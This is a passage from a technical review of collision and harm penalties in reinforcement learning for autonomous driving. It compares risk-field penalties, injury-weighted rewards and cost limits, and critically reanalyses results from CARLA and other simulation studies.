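Staged scenes distort what the agent learns when it can't tell them from ordinary ones. If a child runs out from behind every tenth parked van in training, the agent learns to crawl past all parked vans, although almost none of them hides a running child on a real street. The designer again needs weights, this time to make staged scenes count in proportion to their real frequency, which may be hard to find for rare events.

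### Charging for danger before the impact

An agent gets far more feedback if it loses points for dangerous situations as well as for crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind at CARLA junctions without traffic lights. They surround each vehicle and obstacle with an elliptical risk field. Along one direction, the penalty is

$$P = \left[1 + \left(\frac{d - c}{r}\right)^{k}\right]^{-4}$$

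Here $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, $c$ is now the distance at which their bodies touch, and $r$ is the clearance the designer wants. The exponent $k$ is 2 or 4, depending on how the vehicles are moving relative to each other. The penalty is 1 at contact and falls to 1/16 at the desired clearance.

The program calculates the field twice and gives each version half the weight. In the first, the clearance is fixed at 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. In the second, it depends on speed and on pessimistic assumptions about braking. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 6 m/s, the program assumes that the car accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², which gives a clearance of 9.7 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second version instead uses a worst-case time to collision, with a penalty that begins below 7 seconds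 and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

The risk penalty at each step depends only on the most dangerous neighbour. It is at most 1 point, which equals the agent's reward for driving at full speed, so progress can't outweigh the most extreme danger.

Abouelazm and colleagues compared an agent trained on the full reward with one trained without the risk penalty. The two rewards were otherwise identical, with terms for traffic rules, progress, driving style and comfort. They tested both agents at three junctions that neither had seen, with traffic at half, three quarters and all of the maximum density:

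| Outcome (% of runs) | Half density: without / with risk penalty | Three quarters: without / with | Full density: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 35.5 / 19.6 | 53.9 / 30.5 | 62.7 / 38.8 |
| Left the road | 0.2 / 7.3 | 0.1 / 8.9 | 0.0 / 12.8 |
| Reached the goal | 64.0 / 73.1 | 45.5 / 60.6 | 36.3 / 48.4 |

The abstract gives the average reduction in collisions as 21 per cent, but these figures show a drop of 21 percentage points, which means the risk penalty prevented about 42 per cent of collisions. The share of runs in which the car left the road rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, offsetting nearly half of the drop in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off. They don't report impact speeds, and the scenes contained vehicles and obstacles but no pedestrians, so the experiment can't show whether injuries fell as much as collisions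 did.

The drawback of such a penalty is that it punishes behaviour instead of outcomes. An agent that passes close to a parked car without touching it still loses points, and it may accept a worse result elsewhere to avoid losing them. Knox and colleagues found rewards or penalties for behaviour in 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed. None of the eight they studied closely separated these terms from the outcomes the designers cared about.

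There are safe ways to give early feedback. The best known uses a potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each situation, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

when the car moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. If $\Phi$ is minus the estimated harm ahead, the agent loses points as danger rises and gets them back as it passes. Over a whole run these payments cancel, apart from an amount set by the starting situation, provided that $\Phi$ is zero at the end. The best policy therefore stays the same, even if the estimate of harm is poor. A poor estimate only makes learning slower.

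Huang and colleagues tested whether warnings of danger could replace the collision penalty. Their reward function uses vision-language models, which process images and text together. One model compares an overhead view of the scene with two sentences, one about a clear road and one about two cars that have collided. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle, a second model generates a description of the danger from the last few camera frames. The more closely the image matches that description, the lower the speed that earns the agent the most points.

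In the test, striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist carried no penalty and the run continued. Hitting another vehicle carried no penalty either, but it ended the run, so the agent still lost whatever it might have earned afterwards. Huang and colleagues trained three agents this way, and repeated each training three times:

| Reward | Recent training runs with a vulnerable road user struck | Such collisions over the whole of training |
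|---|---|---|
| Smooth driving only | 33% | 556 |
| Fixed sentences about cars | 34% | 608 |
| Fixed sentences plus described dangers | 27% | 476 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the warnings alone give the agent sufficient guidance. The evidence for this is poor, because the car strikes somebody in more than a quarter of its runs. The agent's lead over the other two is uncertain, since the total of 476 has a standard deviation of 176 across the three repetitions. The test penalized no agent for striking people, so it can't show how many of these collisions a penalty would have prevented.

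On the test routes, the third agent hit things at 0.7 km/h on average, compared with 3.9 and 4.6 km/h for the others. Each agent made only about 30 test drives, so these averages are based on roughly six, sixteen and four collisions respectively. The agent with the fewest collisions also had the highest average impact speed, so it would rank first if every collision counted equally and last if the agents were compared by impact speed.

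### A limit in place of a price

A cost limit spares the designer from choosing a multiplier. With $R$ for the total reward from progress and comfort, $C$ for the total harm and $d$ for the limit, the agent's task is:

$$\text{maximise } E[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C] \le d$$

A common way to train such an agent is to let the program find the multiplier. The agent learns from $R - \lambda C$, an ordinary reward with a penalty of size $\lambda$. After each round of training, the program compares the average harm $\bar{C}$ with the limit $d$ and adjusts the penalty:

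$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent causes too much harm, $\lambda$ rises and collisions become more expensive. If harm is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

The designer now has to choose the limit $d$, which is easier to discuss with a regulator than a penalty in points. What $d$ permits still depends on how $C$ measures harm. If $C$ counts people struck and the limit is one per 1,000 km, a car complies even if it hits all of them at 60 km/h. If $C$ is the risk of death and the limit is 0.006 per 1,000 km, the car may hit one person per 1,000 km at 20 km/h, or one per 30,000 km at 60 km/h.

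Rare collisions make the estimate of $\bar{C}$ noisy too, because it is an average over them. In the mixture of nine slow impacts to one fast one, an estimate of expected deaths from ten collisions has a relative error of 77 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a simple count. The program may then raise the penalty sharply after one unlucky crash and let it drop during a lucky stretch. Smaller adjustments keep the penalty steadier but lengthen the training.

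A limit also permits harm up to that level. If the agent can comply easily, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and harm carries almost no penalty until the total reaches the limit again. The agent then has no reason to reduce expected deaths further, even if it could halve them while losing almost no progress. Keeping a modest injury-based penalty in $R$ as well as the limit solves this, but the designer still has to choose a multiplier. The final $\lambda$ is a useful check with or without this penalty. If the agent earns 0.001 points per kilometre and a kilometre is worth one dollar, a final $\lambda$ of 165 implies a value of only $165,000 per death, so the limit is probably too loose.

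Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take safety out of the learning. Their agent learns only what to aim for, such as a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which vehicles should go first. A conventional planner then searches for the best path and rejects any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle. They demonstrated the system on a difficult double merge with videos, but reported no crash rates or comparisons with other methods. The rarity of accidents isn't a problem for the planner because it doesn't learn from them. But when every path ends in a collision, a rule against collisions doesn't help the planner choose, and it would still need an estimate of injury to decide how hard to brake and what to hit.

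## Testing the two penalties against each other

The calculations so far assume an agent that has learned its reward perfectly. Real agents don't, so the penalties also need to be tested by experiment. Porav and Newman trained one policy on reward 1, which subtracts a point for each person involved in a collision, and another on reward 2, which subtracts each person's estimated risk of death. They tested both policies in the same simulated emergencies and compared them with a car that only brakes in a straight line.

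Both policies caused less harm than braking alone. Overall, reward 2 did slightly better than reward 1 for pedestrians and much better for car occupants. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single reported training run for each reward.

### The emergencies

The scenes take place in CARLA, a simulator with streets that contain cars, pedestrians and buildings. It also supplies speeds and detailed collision data (*CARLA*, 2017), so a program can calculate either reward at the moment of impact.

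A training scene begins 0.25 to 1.5 seconds before a possible collision, with the car travelling at 1 to 30 m/s (4 to 108 km/h). The program uses one random draw to decide whether a pedestrian's path will meet the car's and another to decide whether a vehicle's will, each with a 50% chance. If the draws are independent, a quarter of the scenes contain both dangers and a quarter contain neither. The pedestrian moves at 1 to 5 m/s, from a slow walk to a run, and up to ten more cars and ten more pedestrians may be nearby.

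Nobody else in the scene brakes or turns to avoid the crash. This makes the scenes harder than real traffic, where an oncoming driver would often slow down. It may also distort the choice between braking and steering, though it's hard to say in which direction, because both swerving into the next lane and braking hard in front of another car are more dangerous when the other driver doesn't react.

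### How the agent sees and learns

The agent receives a segmented image, a 64-by-64 grid in which each pixel carries one of 13 labels, such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. CARLA supplies these labels without error, so the experiment leaves out the recognition mistakes that a real car would make. All cars have the same label, so the agent can't tell a full car from an empty one, although both rewards count the people inside.

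Porav and Newman built the agent in three stages. The first is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 128 numbers from which it can roughly redraw the scene. They trained it on 200,000 frames from CARLA's built-in autopilot, adding random disturbances to the autopilot's controls. The second is a neural network with a memory of earlier frames. They trained it on 850 recorded sequences of about 15 seconds each to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones and the car's latest action. The third is the controller, which receives both the current and the predicted numbers and so gets some indication of how everything is moving.

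The controller is trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angle. One network, the actor, chooses the steering and the brake or throttle position, and training adjusts it towards actions that a second network, the critic, rates more highly. Only the controller's training uses the reward, so both policies can use the same compressor and predictor.

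Choosing an action takes about 30 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At 30 m/s, the car covers 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, which is a fifth of the distance it has left when the time to collision (TTC) is half a second.

### What each policy achieved

Porav and Newman tested all three policies on identical scenes, systematically varying the TTC, the speed and the surrounding traffic. They scored every collision with the two curves from reward 2. They label the results as probabilities of severe injury, but both curves predict death, so the figures below are average risks of death in per cent. The last row is the unweighted sum of the twelve combinations.

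| TTC (s) | Speed (m/s) | Pedestrian: braking | Pedestrian: reward 1 | Pedestrian: reward 2 | Occupant: braking | Occupant: reward 1 | Occupant: reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.886 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.400 | 2.462 | 1.087 | 0.372 | 0.467 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 6.080 | 2.860 | 3.487 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
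| 0.75 | 20 | 0.360 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.603 | 0.754 | 0.124 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 1.650 | 1.799 | 1.633 | 1.240 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 0.828 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 15.546 | 7.478 | 6.433 | 3.363 | 2.350 | 0.804 |

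Reward 1 cuts the summed risk to pedestrians by 52 per cent compared with braking, and reward 2 cuts it by 59 per cent. For occupants, the reductions are 30 and 76 per cent. Most of the benefit to pedestrians therefore comes from replacing the braking system with either learned policy. Switching from reward 1 to reward 2 lowers the remaining risk to pedestrians by 14 per cent and to occupants by 66 per cent.

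The 14 per cent depends on a single combination, a TTC of 0.5 seconds at 20 m/s, where reward 2 more than halves the risk. Without it, reward 2 would be about 7 per cent worse for pedestrians than reward 1. The result for occupants is more robust, since their risk stays more than 50 per cent lower under reward 2 no matter which single combination is left out.

An unweighted sum also counts a pedestrian emergency at 108 km/h as heavily as one at 36 km/h, although pedestrians are far more common on slow streets. For each speed, the next table gives the change in risk compared with straight-line braking, summed over the four TTC values.

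| Speed | Pedestrians, reward 1 | Pedestrians, reward 2 | Occupants, reward 1 | Occupants, reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | −86% | −95% | −87% | −100% |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | −54% | −78% | +25% | −86% |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | −46% | −40% | −54% | −72% |

The occupant figures at 10 m/s matter little, because occupants' risk under braking is already close to zero. Reward 2 is better for pedestrians at the two lower speeds and slightly worse at motorway speed. If these differences are real, the designer of a city car has more reason to prefer reward 2 than the overall sums suggest.

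With a second or more of warning, both learned policies reduce the pedestrian risk to zero. A car can't stop from 30 m/s in one second, so with only that much warning they almost certainly steered around the pedestrian. As expected, the two penalties lead to the same result when the car can avoid the collision.

Reward 1 has its worst results for occupants at 20 m/s, where their risk is about a quarter higher than with braking alone at TTCs of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds. The agent may be steering away from pedestrians and into other cars, with no incentive to make those crashes less severe. Under reward 2, halving delta-v cuts the penalty for an occupant by a factor of 16. This may be why occupants gain so much from reward 2, even though its penalty is usually smaller for an occupant than for a pedestrian. Porav and Newman don't report delta-v or what the car hit, so both explanations are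 guesses.

### The exception at 30 m/s

Porav and Newman write that reward 2 improves the pedestrian results everywhere except at 0.75 seconds and 30 m/s, but this is inconsistent with their figures. Reward 2 gives a risk of 1.633 per cent there, slightly less than braking, while reward 1 does worse than braking.

The real exception is at 0.5 seconds and 30 m/s, where reward 2 gives a lower risk than braking but a higher risk than reward 1 for both groups. The risk for pedestrians is 3.487 per cent under reward 2 and 2.860 per cent under reward 1, and for occupants it is 0.663 per cent and 0.579 per cent. Porav and Newman also claim an outright improvement for occupants in all areas. This is true compared with braking, apart from one tie at zero, but not compared with reward 1.

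An injury-based penalty adds little in these scenes. Full braking would only slow the car from 108 to 89 km/h before it hit a stationary pedestrian, reducing the risk of death from 94 to 75 per cent, so both rewards favour trying to miss. Even so, the reward 2 agent shouldn't do worse on a score calculated from the risks it was trained to reduce. It could almost certainly have raised its return by driving as the reward 1 agent did, since that would have lowered the risk to both groups. Either its training stopped short of the best policy or the difference is due to chance, and neither explanation is evidence against the penalty itself.

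### How far to trust the differences

Chance is hard to rule out with one training run per reward, because reward 2 would come out ahead half the time even if the penalty made no difference.

Training runs vary because the program makes random choices, such as the networks' starting values and the order of the scenes. A number called the training seed fixes these choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which ten agents with identical settings but different seeds learned to control a simulated running robot. When the researchers split the agents into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. That experiment used a different algorithm from DDPG. In a separate test of DDPG on the same robot, the 95 per cent interval ran from 27 per cent below the average score to 31 per cent above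 it.

Driving agents' results also vary between training runs. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a CARLA agent trained with five seeds, where the best seed had twice the success rate of the worst. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained two sets of agents with the same settings in another driving simulator for *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. The share of runs with very high collision costs differed between the sets by about 7 to 8 percentage points. Variation of this size could easily produce the 14 per cent gap for pedestrians. It is harder to explain the gap for occupants this way, because their risk under reward 1 is almost three times their risk under reward 2.

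The test scenes may also add some noise. Porav and Newman fixed the random numbers in each scene so that they could repeat it exactly. But Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found that CARLA runs with the same seed match only until a collision, after which the physics engine can produce different results. One of their scenes gave driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 on different runs. If the version that Porav and Newman used behaved the same way, the noise would affect the occupant results more than the pedestrian ones, because the pedestrian curve uses only the speed just before the first contact, while delta-v also depends on what happens during the crash.

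The braking results may show such noise. At 30 m/s, the occupants' risk is 0.015 per cent with one second of warning but 0.245 per cent with a second and a half, even though the extra half second would cut the impact speed against a stationary obstacle from 64 to 15 km/h. Moving traffic could explain part of the increase in risk, but so could a few unlucky crashes, and the paper doesn't give the number of scenes used for each figure.

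The risks are also much too low to be risks per crash. A pedestrian standing 0.5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s would face a 75 per cent risk of death under full braking, but the average risk under braking is 6 per cent, so most of the cases in that average must have involved no pedestrian impact. The figures can therefore help to compare policies, but they don't measure how dangerous a collision was.

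They also cannot show whether reward 2 prevented collisions or made them less severe. For reward 1, Porav and Newman present collision rates only as coloured maps of the improvement over braking. They give numbers for reward 2, to compare it with an earlier braking system by Chae and colleagues, and its pedestrian collision rate is 21.8 per cent at a TTC of 0.5 seconds. Reward 1's average pedestrian risk at that TTC is about 19 per cent higher than reward 2's. That would mean deadlier impacts if reward 1's collision rate was also 21.8 per cent, or more impacts that were equally deadly if its rate was about 26 per cent.

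Scoring both policies with reward 2's curves favors the agent trained on reward 2, because only that agent was trained on them. This would matter little if the curves were certainly right, but both may be wrong in places, and an agent that exploits their errors can score better without preventing any injuries.

The comparison with braking has a different fault. The learned policies can steer but the baseline can't, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of steering from the benefit of learning. A conventional program that could also steer might have done as well. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two rewards, since both agents have the same controls.

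Reward 2's penalties are also much smaller than reward 1's. The difference in scale doesn't affect which policy is best here, but it can affect how well a neural network learns. When Henderson and colleagues rescaled a DDPG agent's rewards, the effect varied between tasks and was sometimes large. On the running robot, the agent failed to learn when they multiplied its rewards by less than 0.01. That threshold doesn't apply to a different task, and some researchers shrink rewards on purpose to help DDPG, so the smaller scale could have helped or hindered learning with reward 2.

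Both rewards consist only of a collision term, so they don't penalize an agent for braking hard or swerving for no reason in scenes with no planned danger. Porav and Newman recorded whether the car left its lane and whether it hit a static object, but they don't report either result.

### A fairer comparison

A better experiment would need at least three penalties, because reward 2 differs from reward 1 in two ways. Its penalty increases with impact speed, and it also differs between pedestrians and occupants. A third agent could receive a fixed penalty for each pedestrian and a smaller one for each occupant, regardless of speed, with both set to the average risk in the training scenes. If this agent did as well as the one trained with reward 2, the weighting of people would explain the gain, but if it did no better than the one trained with reward 1, the gain would come from accounting for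 speed.

Every agent should have the same images, networks, steering and brakes. Training further agents that can only brake would show how much steering contributes. The baseline should be able to steer too. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared their learned policies with a conventional planner that repeatedly recalculates a short path around obstacles. The learned policies consistently did better in three kinds of intersection emergency, so an agent can beat a stronger baseline than straight-line braking. An experimenter could also have the planner minimise each penalty in turn, which would compare the penalties without the randomness of training.

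To put the two penalties on the same scale, the experimenter can run the braking car through the training scenes, record each penalty's average value per person struck, and multiply the injury-based penalty so that the averages match. For pedestrians, with nine impacts at 20 km/h for every one at 60 km/h, the multiplier would be about 42. It would be wise to also train some agents with a third of that multiplier and some with three times as much. Since the best policy in these scenes is the same at every scale, any large change in the results would come from the learning algorithm. The experimenter should pick the scale for each penalty with one set of seeds and run the comparison with new ones, so that the result doesn't depend on a lucky run.

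Experimenters should train agents on each penalty with several random seeds, because with only one or two, one penalty can easily look better by chance. If two penalties are equally good, the chance that every agent trained on the first beats every agent trained on the second is 1 in 2 with one seed each, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 252 with five. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured how the uncertainty of safety experiments shrinks as seeds are added. It fell quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the study used ten. Where possible, agents trained on different penalties should share starting values and training scenes, so that the experimenter can compare them in pairs.

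Even a large difference between policies can be uncertain when collisions are rare. In *MOVER* (2026), a study of driving planners, one planner had 18 collisions and another had 29 in the same tests, a reduction of 38 per cent. An exact test gave a probability of 0.14 that a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the planners had equal collision rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14 per cent reduction at the 5 per cent significance level, an experiment would need about 750 collisions per policy if it compared collision counts, or about 4,500 if it compared total risk of death with the same mixture of slow and fast impacts. These figures assume that collisions are independent, and comparing the policies scene by scene would lower them. Testing on more scenes can't replace training with more seeds, because it measures one trained agent more precisely but doesn't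 show how agents trained with other seeds would perform.

The scenes should vary the TTC in small steps and hold everything else constant. Bulat and colleagues vary the width of a gap between parked cars this way to find the width at which an agent stops attempting to pass and the width at which it stops passing cleanly. In emergency scenes, the same method would find the TTC at which each policy hits the pedestrian in half the runs. Below that TTC, the experimenter could compare impact speeds. Each scene should run several times because repeated CARLA runs may diverge after contact.

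Monfort and Mueller's American curves would suit the pedestrian score because scoring with the German curve could favor agents trained on it. The choice of curve can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose that in ten identical emergencies, one policy brakes and hits all ten pedestrians at 30 km/h, while another swerves and hits only two, at 60 km/h. The German curve gives 0.15 expected deaths for braking and 0.36 for swerving, and the American death curve gives 0.08 and 0.48, so braking is better on both. But the American curve for serious injury or worse gives 1.65 expected injuries for braking and 1.50 for swerving, so swerving is better. The experimenter should therefore score with both American curves, and should also use a newer curve for car occupants.

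For each policy, the results should include how many pedestrians and how many occupants were struck, and the full spread of impact speeds and delta-v. Another researcher could then apply a different injury-risk curve without repeating the experiment. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, who describe Waymo's tests of emergency manoeuvres, include both a collision metric and a serious-injury metric. The two metrics can give different impressions of the same system. In simulated conflicts that Waymo (2022) reports, a model of an attentive driver, who could brake or swerve, prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes and removed 84 per cent of the serious-injury risk. Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent and removed 93 per cent. It therefore left a third fewer crashes than the model driver and less than half as much serious-injury risk.

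The agents also need long, uneventful routes and a reward for completing them. *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles* (Merola, Falchi and colleagues) adds such rewards even for an emergency agent, because a penalty for damage alone gives it too little to learn from. Once progress is rewarded, no single multiplier on the penalties is fair to both. The experimenter should train agents at several multipliers for each penalty, then compare the expected deaths caused by agents that take equally long to finish their routes.

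An agent can look safe because it hardly drives. In the hardest of Tetteh and Fleming's settings, their new method lowered the share of runs with very high collision costs from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. But 28.6 per cent of its runs had no collision cost and almost no reward for driving, compared with 5.2 per cent under the older method. A combined driving score can have the opposite fault and favour an agent that hits things to keep moving. When two parked cars blocked the road in Bulat and colleagues' tests, an agent that pushed through them averaged 52.2 points on CARLA's usual score, while agents that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. A test of the two penalties should therefore report travel time, completed routes, collisions, and the number of times the car braked hard or swerved without cause as separate results.

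Before training starts, the experimenter should write down what the theory predicts. Agents trained with reward 2 should strike at least as many people as agents trained with reward 1 but kill fewer, with most of the difference in scenes where the car can't avoid contact. If the reward 2 agents instead struck clearly fewer people, the reward 1 agents would have failed to minimize the number of people struck, which is all they were trained to do. That could still be a practical reason to use reward 2, because it might be easier to learn from, but the experimenter would first have to check whether the difference disappeared with longer training.

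## Results from other agents trained on harm

Porav and Newman changed only the collision penalty in their experiment. Other researchers have also built cars designed to reduce harm, and some ran larger tests, but they usually changed several things at once. Their cars mostly did less harm than the ones they were compared with, but it is much harder to tell how much of the improvement came from weighting collisions by severity.

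### A small speed term beside a large fixed charge

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that can brake but not steer. Ten times a second it chooses between no braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The car starts at 10 to 60 km/h, and in half of the runs a pedestrian walks into its path when it is 1.5 to 4 seconds away. If the car comes within 3 metres of the crossing pedestrian, the program counts a collision and subtracts

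$$0.01v^2 + 100$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, apparently in metres per second like the other speeds in the paper. A collision at 10 km/h then costs 100.1 points and one at 60 km/h costs 102.8. The fixed part is 97 per cent of the penalty at top speed, whereas in Cai and Hsu's formula it is about 1 per cent.

Chae and colleagues included speed because they expected that, without it, the agent wouldn't slow down before a crash it couldn't avoid. A difference of less than 3 points in 100 looks too small to change that, but the agent has to weigh it only against the penalty for braking. For every metre per second of speed it sheds, the agent loses $0.1 + 0.001d^2$ points, where $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian in metres. Shedding that speed also lowers the collision penalty by about $0.02v$. If a crash is certain, and discounting is ignored, braking therefore pays when

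$$0.02v > 0.1 + 0.001d^2$$

At 60 km/h this condition holds within about 15 metres of the pedestrian, but below 18 km/h it never holds. With the fixed penalty alone, the left side would be zero, so the agent would never gain by braking. The speed term is thus just large enough to make braking worthwhile in fast collisions.

The experiment doesn't test this reasoning. From any of the starting speeds, full braking stops the car 3 metres short of the pedestrian if it has about 1.2 seconds of warning. The training scenes gave at least 1.5 seconds, so no crash in training was unavoidable from the start. In tests with 10,000 runs at each time to collision, the agent avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds of warning, but it had some collisions with less. Chae and colleagues found that in those runs the car had braked fully but was going too fast to stop. Collision rates can't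 show whether the speed term made these impacts gentler, and the experiment didn't include an agent with a purely fixed penalty for comparison.

The clearer result is that replaying rare collisions made training more stable. Chae and colleagues kept a separate "trauma memory" of 1,000 collision steps and added 10 of them to every 32 ordinary steps the agent learned from. The score settled after about 2,000 runs with this memory, whereas the policy kept fluctuating without it. The extra collisions could have made the agent too cautious, because the researchers did not correct for them. However, in every test run where pedestrians stayed on the pavement, the agent drove past without stopping unnecessarily.

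A newer design would make the missing comparison fairly easy. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving agents, the collision penalty is $\alpha + 0.1|v|$, and the program draws $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 for each agent in each run. Sisask and colleagues' random factor scales the whole penalty, so the ratio between the penalties for a fast crash and a slow one stays fixed. In the newer design, that ratio changes with $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, the penalty is 0 for a collision at a standstill and 1 point for one at 10 m/s. With $\alpha = 3$, the penalties are 3 and 4 points. Because the network receives $\alpha$ as an input, an experimenter could run one trained network at both settings and compare the impact speeds. The total size of the penalty would differ too, so the experimenter would also have to check how often each setting led to a collision.

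### Charging for harm before it happens

Li and Okhrin come closer to comparing penalties in everyday traffic. They revised their paper in November 2025 and renamed it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. All their agents have the fixed penalties for hitting a vehicle or a vulnerable road user, and some also have a cost based on estimated harm. They trained the agents on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on 75 others.

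The cost applies to the agent's planned path, up to two seconds ahead. It uses Geisslinger and colleagues' measure of risk, which is collision probability times harm, and three of their principles for distributing risk. A selfish version counts only the risk to the agent's own car. The agent either loses reward in proportion to the cost or has to keep the cost under a limit. The table gives the average risks in the test scenes.

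| What the agent was trained on | Risk to others | Risk to its own car |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charges only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed charges and a penalty for harm to its own car | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Fixed charges and a penalty for harm to everyone | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Fixed charges and a limit of 0.6 on harm to its own car | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Fixed charges and a limit of 0.6 on harm to everyone | 0.071 | 0.029 |
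| The same limit on harm to everyone, without extra replay of risky steps | 0.165 | 0.049 |

Compared with fixed penalties alone, the cost for harm to everyone lowers the risk to others by 60 per cent when applied as a penalty and by 82 per cent when applied as a limit. However, this cost also gives the agent a signal before any collision. An agent with only fixed penalties loses nothing for squeezing past a cyclist unless it hits someone. In one test scene, on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic, such an agent tried to squeeze past, while the agent with the limit on harm to everyone stayed behind the cyclist. A cost based only on the probability of a collision might also have kept the fixed-penalty agent behind the cyclist.

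The selfish agents' penalty counts only harm to their own car, yet it lowers the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.164. Counting everyone's injuries lowers it only slightly further, to 0.158. Li and Okhrin suggest that a car that chooses smoother and safer paths for itself also protects the people around it.

The cost limit alone doesn't explain the lowest figure either. That agent also replayed its most informative steps more often, because most steps had a cost near zero and the risky ones were easy to miss. Without this replay, the same limit gave a risk to others of 0.165, slightly worse than the plain penalty. During training with a looser limit of 1.0, only the agent with replay and a memory of earlier steps stayed within it, so a designer can set a limit that the learning algorithm fails to meet.

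Li and Okhrin would need one more agent, with the harm of every collision set to 1, to isolate the effect of the injury weighting. It would get the same early warnings from the same predictions, but would treat gentle and deadly collisions alike. It would also help to score all the agents on something other than the risk formula used to train some of them. Li and Okhrin report that, over five random seeds, their policy had 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts than agents that were equally successful at the task. This is good evidence of safer driving, but it doesn't measure how severe the remaining conflicts were.

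The absolute risks are also puzzling. Li and Okhrin compute harm as

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{4.457-0.177\,\Delta v}}$$

with small adjustments for side and rear impacts. In one left-turn scene, the agent with fixed charges nearly hits another car, and the risk reaches 0.7. If $\Delta v$ is in metres per second, a harm of 0.7 takes a delta-v of more than 100 km/h, in a simulation where the agent can't drive faster than 80. Perhaps the score adds up several risks, or perhaps the program used kilometres per hour. In the second case the harm would already be 0.93 at a delta-v of 40 km/h, so all faster crashes would cost nearly the same and the injury-based cost would behave much like a uniform one. The code is public, so another researcher could find out.

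Using metres per second would instead understate the harm to pedestrians, because Li and Okhrin list the same coefficients for everyone. A pedestrian struck at 50 km/h by a 1,500 kg car would have a harm of only 0.11. On the newer pedestrian curves, the risk of serious injury at that speed is between 0.35 and 0.55.

### Fewer collisions but more harm

The agent in *How to Brake?* drives the middle vehicle in a line of three. The first vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same after a radio delay. The agent has to brake hard enough to avoid hitting the first vehicle, but not so hard that the last one hits it. The reward function subtracts points for short gaps, a low time to collision and jerky control, in addition to the penalty on squared closing speed and the bonus for avoiding a collision.

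The harm score that Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg use to compare strategies is close to the penalty. For each collision, it squares the closing speed and divides the result between the two vehicles, with the larger share going to the lighter one. The shares add up to the squared closing speed whatever the vehicles weigh, so doubling the closing speed quadruples the total harm. Under Joksch's occupant curve, harm would increase 16-fold. The score therefore measures something like crash energy, and a designer who wants the penalty to reflect expected deaths would need a steeper one.

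The three researchers compared the agent with a formula that computes the best constant deceleration for the middle vehicle, and with a hybrid that uses whichever of the two it predicts will cause less harm. They chose an agent that hadn't finished training to see whether the formula could protect against a poor policy. The table below shows the results over 5,000 scenarios, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres between vehicles. Its last column divides the average harm by the share of scenarios with a collision.

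| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm | Harm per scenario with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 4,263 | 9.85 | 11.6 |
| Half-trained agent | 3,737 | 12.23 | 16.4 |
| Hybrid | 2,995 | 7.36 | 12.3 |

The agent had 12 per cent fewer collisions than the formula but did 24 per cent more harm, so the two strategies rank differently by collisions than by harm. The result does not show which penalty trains a better agent, because no agent in the experiment was trained with a uniform penalty.

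The hybrid avoided 2,005 collisions, five more than should be possible if it chose either the formula or the agent at the start of each scenario. The formula alone avoided a collision in 737 scenarios and the agent alone in 1,263, so choosing between them could avoid at most 2,000, and only if they never succeeded in the same scenario. The hybrid may have switched between them partway through some scenarios, or the scenarios may have differed slightly between tests.

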